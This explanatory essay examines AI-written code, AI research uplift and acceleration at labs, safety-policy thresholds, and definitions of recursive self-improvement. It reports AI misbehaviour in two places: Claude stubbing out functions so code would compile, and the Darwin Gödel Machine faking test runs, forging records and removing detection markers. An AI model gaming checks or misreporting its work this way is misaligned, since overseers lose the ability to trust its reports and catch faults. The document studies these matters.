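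When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions and left the code to Claude. When he asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile, or translate into a runnable form, Claude did so partly by replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders. Sumner also noticed long comments defending workarounds, so he told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Before merging, he read much of the code beside the original and checked that the tests were really running. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

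GitHub took a more gradual approach with the software that runs its Copilot agent. In about fourteen and a half weeks, it replaced a TypeScript program with more than 800,000 lines of Rust, most of them written by agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team merged the work in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while continuing to release new versions. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the rewrite, wrote that one this size "wasn't affordable before agents" (*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, 2026). According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), he estimated that it took about $120,000 in AI costs and three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

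GitHub advertised the Rust migration of its Copilot runtime as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates connected the new program to other software and reviewed the changes. He also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines.

### Why a rewrite suits AI

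People could trust so much unread code because they had a finished original and a large set of tests. The original served as a specification, according to Engineer's Codex, and settled nearly every question about what the new program should do. The tests showed, automatically and within minutes or hours, whether the new program did the same thing. Bun's tests make over a million separate checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. According to Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, GitHub ran its existing tests against each replacement part throughout.

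Some mistakes got through in places the tests did not cover. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and broke after it, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the original code had a necessary step inside a check. Rust removes such checks from the finished program by design, so the step was removed too. As a result, a feature for updating web pages during development failed in the released version but worked in the version that programmers use for testing.

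Releasing the new code took longer than writing it. Claude finished translating Bun into Rust on May 14, but Bun (2026) did not release a stable version until August 20. In July, Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, argued that the reported cost of $165,000 was too low because it left out the test machines and all the work after the merge. He found 2,475 open pull requests from Bun's automated account. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, reported that the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests in all by mid-August and listed several missed release dates. The rewrite did not cause all of the delay, since the release also contained many new features and fixes for over 2,900 issues. The new code was also already working in Claude Code, which Anthropic had shipped with it since June. Willison confirmed that it was there by finding the names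 of 563 Rust files in his own copy, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed".

New software has no original to copy, so someone has to decide what it should do. Engineer's Codex notes that this often happens through trial and error. Microsoft's trial of a coding agent, which began with the weaker models of 2025, shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The .NET team merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests. By the team's measure, the agent succeeded at 85% of clean-up and removal tasks but only 55% of tasks meant to make the software faster, and it struggled with judgements about overall design.

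### How strong the sign is

This sign is imprecise. One company can truthfully report 82% or 90% for the same code, and neither figure measures how much of the model-training software AI wrote. A useful version would have to specify the kind of code, the unit of counting and what the total includes.

The share of code written by AI is also easy to inflate. Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code, but a company can still raise its share by having AI write more tests or by merging code that nobody needed. A high share is good advertising for companies that sell coding agents. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its figures while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. GitHub's headline about one engineer also promoted the product that did the work.

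Outsiders can't check Anthropic's share because the code is private. Bun is an exception, since its code is public. Piirainen could see that Bun's automated account had made 15,800 changes in a month, compared with 790 by Sumner, and Lockwood could see that the release was late. Public projects like Bun are the best check on what companies report about their private code.

This sign appeared early enough to serve as a warning, but it has little further use for predicting when AGI will arrive. The share of code written by AI cannot exceed 100%, so a rise from 80% to 95% will help little in judging whether AGI is three years away or thirty.

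The remaining test is the likelihood ratio, where there is a serious objection. A high share of AI-written code fits a world where AI is advancing quickly toward AGI, but it also fits one where AI has made typing code easier and changed little else. Models have huge amounts of public code to learn from, tests and compilers can check their work automatically, and companies save money as soon as the results are good enough. All of this would be true even if AGI were decades away. If AI would write most of the code at leading labs in 95% of the worlds where AGI is near and 60% of the others, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6. Someone who initially put the probability that AGI is near at 20% should then raise it to 28%.

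The trend does matter, perhaps more than the level, but the share of code written by AI is the wrong trend to watch. A tool that only saves typing could also take that share from 3% to 80% in fifteen months, once it became good enough for everyone to adopt at the same time. Claude's rise from 26% to 76% on open-ended tasks in six months is better evidence of general progress, because the hard part of those tasks is finding out what to do. However, that result relies on a judge from the same family of models and on tasks that Anthropic's engineers chose to delegate. Given both the level and the trend, a ratio of about 2 seems fair, which would take the same person from 20% to 33%. Comparable success at building large new programs, with no original to copy and no tests written in advance, would justify a higher ratio.

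## From more code to faster AI research

More code brings AGI closer only if it speeds up AI research. The extra code has to give researchers an uplift, meaning AI multiplies what each of them gets done. That uplift then has to produce an acceleration, meaning AI capabilities advance faster than in some earlier period. Some of the gain can be lost at each step, so Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code does not imply that its models improve eight times faster, or even twice as fast.

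### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job saves at most the time that part used to take. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. A researcher might spend 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on other work, such as planning experiments and reading results. If AI makes coding eight times faster, the coding takes 2.5 hours and the whole week's work takes 22.5, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the researcher could be at most twice as fast.

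In general, if coding is a fraction *p* of the job and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Making coding 80 times faster instead of eight would raise the researcher's overall speed-up only from 1.78 to 1.98 times. If coding were 80% of the job instead of half, making it eight times faster would make the whole job 3.3 times faster.

Anthropic has run into Amdahl's law. As its engineers merge more code, human code review has become a bottleneck. If the researcher used to spend four hours a week reviewing colleagues' code, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take 32 hours and leave almost no time for anything else. The company then has to review faster, review less carefully or let code wait. Having Claude check every change helps, but Anthropic also reports far more new ideas and tools than its staff have time to pursue.

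### Why speed and output give different answers

Thomas Kwa drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same eightfold figure. Kwa works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models. He estimated that coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, which the Amdahl's law calculation seems to rule out.

The Amdahl's law calculation starts from the speed of coding, while the other starts from Anthropic's measurement of code output. The first assumes that researchers want more code and more of everything else in the old proportions. To get 1.8 times as much of both, a researcher would cut coding to about four and a half hours a week. But Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so its researchers must have produced much more code relative to everything else. If they spend their time sensibly, they did this because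 the extra code was worth more to them than a proportional increase in everything.

Kwa puts a number on that value with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be one half. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

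This formula assumes that code can partly, but not fully, make up for other work. Kwa also tried a more general version that let him vary how well code substitutes for other work.

| How well code substitutes for other work | Coding speed-up that explains eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Partly (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
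| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so producing so much code would take an enormous speed-up, which would also free much of their time. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the week coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same output. The effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4 times, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure.

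In the extreme case, which the Amdahl's law calculation assumes, every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Code output could then at most double, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise in code output means this assumption is wrong, unless much of the new code adds nothing to the research.

Much of the extra code may add little. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters most, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. In a 2025 METR trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by a factor in the middle of that range, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times and the uplift is close to 2. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to write code they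 would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a program that maps all the tasks in a project. A reader of Kwa's analysis objected that teams can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done. Some may write more code because they enjoy coding with AI. Anthropic could test part of this model by publishing how many hours its researchers now spend on coding.

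### What researchers report

Asking researchers how much more they produce with AI avoids the problem of counting code. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they did just because AI had made it easy. Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

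People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 open-source developers, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each task. AI slowed them down by about 20% on average, yet afterwards they believed it had sped them up by about 20%. The developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to their inexperience with AI tools. The trial therefore doesn't measure how AI affects the speed of researchers at Anthropic now, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

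METR ran another trial in late 2025. According to Kwa, developers later came to prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could no longer measure uplift by randomised trial. The developers who benefit most from AI are the least willing to join a trial that may require them to work without it.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times faster with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. For instance, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard much faster with AI, but the dashboard may add little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also followed up on seven people who had claimed at least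 a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It was able to examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

| Source | Period | What it estimates | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | February to April 2026 | Value of work, self-reported | 1.4 to 2 |
| METR's survey | February to April 2026 | Speed, self-reported | 3 |
| Anthropic's poll | March 2026 | Output, self-reported | 4 |
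| Kwa | April to June 2026 | Research output, inferred from code | About 2.5 |

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a lower estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*. He thought AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by the spring, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Because self-reports can far exceed reality, an uplift of 1.5 to 3 times seems most likely for Anthropic that spring.

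Later polls gave much higher numbers. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to vote in informal Slack polls, and on average they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its wording and small sample, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

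### From uplift to acceleration

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa uses a model by Greenblatt in which the speed of AI research depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power raised to the power 0.45. If computing power stays on its old trend, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times faster. This resembles the result from Amdahl's law only by coincidence. Doubling the speed of research would require an uplift of about 3.5.

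This helps reconcile two claims from the spring of 2026. Kwa estimated that the uplift at Anthropic was above 2, while the company said in April that AI was still "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Both can be true, because Kwa was estimating how much researchers get done and Anthropic was describing how fast its AI improves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).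 METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast after October 2025 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

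| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

A figure of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how to model task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

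Unreleased models strengthened the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change of pace. The newer internal models continued the faster trend, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The result surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

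The index has other weaknesses. Its benchmarks contain tasks with clear answers, and it is unclear how far progress on them carries over to open-ended work. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on many of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure, and not only in Anthropic's models.

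Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other labs go faster. The published numbers alone are compatible with almost no acceleration, so readers have to trust METR's judgement that the redacted evidence supports a figure near 2.

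Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Since then, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has proposed that labs publish how they allocate computing power and how much of their AI research is done by AI. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures.

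### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Models can improve faster without AI doing any research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that technique, and a company that adopts it will improve its models faster even if its researchers write all their code themselves. But reasoning models had been available for about a year by October 2025, so their arrival does not easily explain why Anthropic sped up then.

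METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, roughly 80% by its subjective estimate. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. The staff reached no consensus, which is unsurprising because the company was growing and changing its tools, people and methods at the same time.

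Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% is too high. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computing power for training that METR ruled out. Suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity and Anthropic also doubled their computing power. In Greenblatt's model, research would go twice as fast with both changes but only 1.46 times as fast with the productivity increase alone, so AI would account for less than half of the gain. After a similar adjustment, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

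If much of the past year's acceleration came from extra chips, it will be harder to repeat, because adding chips takes money, electricity and time, whereas a company can release a better model to all its researchers in a day. This is true even if companies bought the chips because of the uplift from AI. It would then be fair to say that AI indirectly caused the whole gain, but that would be a poor basis for forecasting.

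Acceleration is better evidence that AGI is near than a high share of AI-written code, because a tool that only saved typing could write much of the code without making models improve much faster. Suppose AI would speed up research this much in 60% of worlds where AGI is near and 20% of worlds where it isn't. The likelihood ratio would be 3, which would raise a 20% probability that AGI is near to about 43%. Multiplying by the ratio of 2 for AI-written code as well would count some of the same evidence twice, because writing code is one of the main ways AI speeds up research.

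Acceleration also affects forecasts more directly. Someone who thought AGI was ten years away at the old pace should expect it in about five if progress stays twice as fast. This holds only if the abilities AI still needs for AGI improve as quickly as scores on well-specified tasks, and METR's assessment cannot show whether they do.

### Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have given researchers a roughly tenfold uplift. She works backwards from acceleration to uplift in three steps.

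Cotra separates two sources of progress. Companies train models with more computing power, and researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose a company used to make six units of progress a year, two from computing power and four from better methods. To make 12 units while computing power still contributes two, it needs ten from better methods, 2.5 times as many as before. If the two sources had contributed equally, it would need three times as many. She gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

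Next, she assumes that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If computing power stays fixed, the rate of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so a company needs four to nine times as much labour to find better methods two to three times as fast.

Finally, ideas get harder to find. Each improvement takes more work than the one before, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. Hiring and more computing power used to make up for this, but the number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising just to hold progress at the doubled pace. Cotra estimates that the uplift reaches about 10 after several months of this, though she thinks it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

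She compares the uplift to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. She means more than the output of a ten-person team, because ten people never get ten times as much done as one. On this view, Anthropic probably could not have matched the effect by hiring any number of people.

The result depends heavily on which acceleration figure it starts from. The table shows the first two steps repeated for three of METR's figures, assuming that a third to a half of the earlier progress came from computing power for training.

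| Acceleration | How much faster researchers must find better methods | Uplift before ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 |
| 2.8 | 3.7 to 4.6 times | 14 to 21 |

Tadepalli's point about experiments also applies here. If Anthropic gave its researchers 2.5 times as much computing power as the old trend would have, an uplift of 2.5 would be enough to find better methods 2.5 times as fast. That uplift is Kwa's estimate for the spring and a quarter of Cotra's. Which estimate is closer depends largely on how much computing power Anthropic added for experiments, which outsiders do not know.

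Cotra notes that her estimate agrees well with the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, but this adds little support because the staff were judging their own speed in an emoji poll. Her steps do show more generally that AI has to multiply researchers' work by more than 2 to double the pace of progress by itself. She also argues that the acceleration could compound and lead to superintelligence within a year, which depends on further assumptions about whether each improvement speeds up the next.

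### Thresholds for automated AI research

Each of the three leading American AI labs has a safety policy that names levels of automated AI research at which the risks would call for stronger precautions. The table gives Anthropic's threshold from July 2026, as Cotra describes it, and the thresholds in the early 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies.

| Company and policy | Threshold | Compared with |
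|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Progress is twice as fast, or the company expects it to be, plausibly because AI is automating the research | The fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework ("High") | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework ("Critical") | AI does research better than human scientists, or helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time for several months | Progress in 2024 |
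| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (acceleration) | AI makes progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast | Progress from 2020 to 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (automation) | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | That team's present cost |

OpenAI's "High" level is based on uplift, while Anthropic's threshold is based on acceleration. A company could reach the first well before the second, because much of the uplift doesn't turn into faster progress. A company can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level either through AI that outperforms human scientists at research or through a fivefold acceleration, which is far above METR's estimate for Anthropic. The companies also measure acceleration against different earlier periods, so the same pace of research could count as a doubling at one company but not at another.

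### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR used the private figures to calculate the acceleration behind one leading indicator and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

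METR published a second report on November 5. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra goes further, concluding from the published assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

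Part of the dispute is about measurement. METR's estimate of 1.9 has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2. METR also used a different baseline from the policy's. It compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and a faster baseline would make the acceleration smaller. But AI was already helping researchers somewhat by 2025, which may have raised METR's baseline.

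The policy's wording is also open to interpretation. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it only about 1.7 times as fast, which is too little if the policy requires AI to double the pace by itself. Cotra reads the policy as requiring a doubling of overall progress that is plausibly due to AI, which is easier to meet. In her reading, Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, so a company that tells investors it may imminently meet the threshold is close to saying that it already does.

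## What counts as recursive self-improvement

AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and some people would call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic does not, because its staff still direct the process. The disagreement is mostly about what the term means.

### How the meaning spread

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes I. J. Good's original 1965 argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) repeats Good's conclusion that the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

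Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms people at everything, so self-improvement is a consequence of superhuman intelligence, not a sign that such intelligence is coming. But the argument depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines, so later writers such as Patel can start from automated AI research instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea of recursive self-improvement in the 2000s. He imagined a "seed AI" that understands its own design well enough to rewrite it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at a task. A chess program that learns to play better endgames has improved recursively only if it has also become better at learning.

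Company leaders later applied the term to work that people direct. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that scientists were already two or three times more productive with AI. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) quotes his admission that this was not AI "completely autonomously updating its own code", but he still called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Eric Schmidt's March 2026 definition was much stricter, requiring the system to learn and discover things on its own.

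Anthropic also sets a high bar, requiring a system to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Jack Clark's test is whether someone can tell an AI, "Make a better version of yourself", and leave it to do so. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that this would more likely than not be possible by the end of 2028. The same article uses "recursive self-improvement" more loosely, to include AI that only helps to speed up AI research.

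Researchers have stretched the term further. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), an AI writes and repairs programs that control a simulated robot. The model that writes them never changes, yet the paper reports the gain from repairs as an "RSI delta", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites papers that apply the term to financial trading, urban navigation and recommendation systems.

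*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly, as any process in which AI helps AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI helps even more. This definition covers most of these uses.

| Who uses the term | What has to happen | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000s | AI redesigns itself and gets better at redesigning itself | Build the first version |
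| Altman, June 2025 ("larval version") | Researchers use AI to develop better AI | Direct all the research |
| Schmidt, March 2026 | AI learns and discovers things on its own | Tell it to start |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI designs and develops its successor | Provide computing power |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | AI speeds up AI research, and better AI speeds it up more | Any amount of the work |

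Genewein and colleagues describe three ways recursive self-improvement could work. In one, which they compare to genetic evolution, AI produces better code and designs, such as training methods or chips, for the next generation of AI.

AI can also produce better data. A model may use a lot of computing power to produce a proof, a software tool or a set of worked solutions, and later models can train on the result or look it up instead of repeating the work. The researchers compare this to human culture, which they think has increased people's capabilities far more than genes have in the recent past.

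The remaining mechanism is division of labour. If specialised agents get more done with the same resources, the group can use the savings to add agents and specialise further. The researchers point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. They add that groups of AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel, not from specialising.

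### Three questions

These uses of the term differ in what the process changes (a tool, a model's trained parameters, or a whole successor), who sets the goal and judges the result, and whether each gain makes the next one easier.

Recent surveys divide the subject in similar ways. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) sorts existing methods by the two questions in its title. *Dalek* (2026) describes self-improvement research as a loop defined by what changes, who evaluates it and how the system keeps the result.

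A system can meet all of these descriptions without being recursive. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes recursive self-improvement from adaptation and evolution. An agent is only adapting when it changes its plan halfway through a task, and it is evolving when a fixed procedure updates it from past experience. Recursive self-improvement begins when the updating procedure itself is revised.

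Turing Post asks the more practical question of whether the gains make the next round of research more effective. The two tests can give different results. A faster chip speeds up the next round without revising anyone's procedure, and a revised procedure may be worse than the old one. The practical question matters more for judging how soon AGI will arrive.

### Applying the questions

The table gives a verdict on five cases that people have described as self-improvement or that resemble it.

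| Case | What changes | Who sets the goal and judges the result | Does each gain make the next easier? | Recursive self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler that compiles itself | A tool | Programmers | No | No |
| AlphaZero's self-play | Trained parameters | People choose the game, and its rules decide who wins | Yes, until progress levels off | Yes, within one game |
| Claude Code written mostly by Claude | A tool | Anthropic's engineers | Somewhat | A weak form |
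| GPT-5.3-Codex in its own development | A model in development | OpenAI's staff | Unclear | Not established |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A tool | People choose the tests, and the scores decide | Yes, for a while | Yes, in a limited form |

Many compilers, the programs that translate code into a runnable form, can compile their own code. Suppose a compiler takes 100 seconds to compile itself, and a programmer adds a technique that cuts the running time of any program by 20%. The old compiler builds the new one without using the technique, so the new one still takes 100 seconds to compile itself. The resulting copy has been built with the technique and takes 80 seconds. Compiling it again produces an identical copy. A compiler optimised in this way "may compile faster, but it cannot compile better", according to The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015), so any further gain has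 to come from the programmer.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, kept improving without new ideas from people. Its neural network picked out promising moves, and a search program looked ahead from them and usually found better ones. Training then adjusted the network to pick the better moves, which gave the next search a better starting point. Genewein and colleagues count this as recursive improvement through data, because the program's design stayed the same.

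AlphaZero became superhuman at three games through self-play, but it did not get better at designing AI. It also had a perfect measure of success, because the rules of each game determine who won. Gains from a self-improvement loop are therefore weak evidence that AGI is near unless the loop improves a broad range of abilities or AI research itself.

Claude Code is much closer to AI research. Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop*, a self-published account, describes how Boris Cherny started the tool as a side project at Anthropic in September 2024, and how by January 2026 it was largely writing itself. It says that "every bug fix made the next bug fix faster". This is surely an exaggeration, because fixing the way a tool displays text does not help a model write better code. Some changes do help, such as those that let the agent find the right file sooner, but the underlying model limits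 how much a better tool can improve the results.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. Its staff had used early versions to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results, and the company described the model as instrumental in creating itself. Fixing a fault in training can improve the finished model's parameters, which no change to Claude Code can do. But a person with a good debugging program could have made the same kind of contribution. To establish recursion, OpenAI would have to show that the finished model helped its successor more than its own early versions had helped it.

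### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known experiment in which an AI system repeatedly rewrote its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests each change, as evolution does.

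They started with one simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then had four steps:

1. A fixed program picked an agent from an archive. It favoured agents that had high scores and few descendants, but any agent could be picked.
2. The agent's records of past coding tasks went to a language model, which proposed one new feature.
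3. The agent added the feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted a set of coding tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it had scored worse than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents helped because some of them led to better ones later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. In a comparison run that kept only the latest working version, one bad change made all later progress harder.

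One new feature let the agent view part of a file and replace a few words, where it previously had to view or replace the whole file. Another had it try a task several times and ask a model to choose the best attempt. The language model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, never changed.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in public software, up from 20% at the start. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, compared with 16% for the best agent written by people, according to Kahn. The researchers also tested the evolved agents with other models and on whichever of the two benchmarks the agents had not evolved on.

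| Benchmark and model | Agent evolved on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The evolved agents did better than the original in every case, so the new features helped with more than one model and more than one benchmark. The smallest gain was 4.5 points, for the Polyglot agent on SWE-bench.

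Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gains made further gains easier, by comparing the full system with a run in which the original agent made all the changes. In that run, scores rose early and then levelled off well below those of the full system. Improved agents were apparently better at making improvements, which is what Yudkowsky meant by recursive self-improvement. It is unknown whether the gains would have continued beyond 80 rounds, and a single run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

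People controlled the goal and the judging. They chose the benchmarks and wrote the program that picked parent agents, and the agents could change neither. This control helped the researchers catch cheating. Kahn reports that the system sometimes claimed to have run tests it had not run, and forged the records. When the researchers rewarded it for making fewer such claims, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect them. The researchers caught this because the system could not alter the history of its own code.

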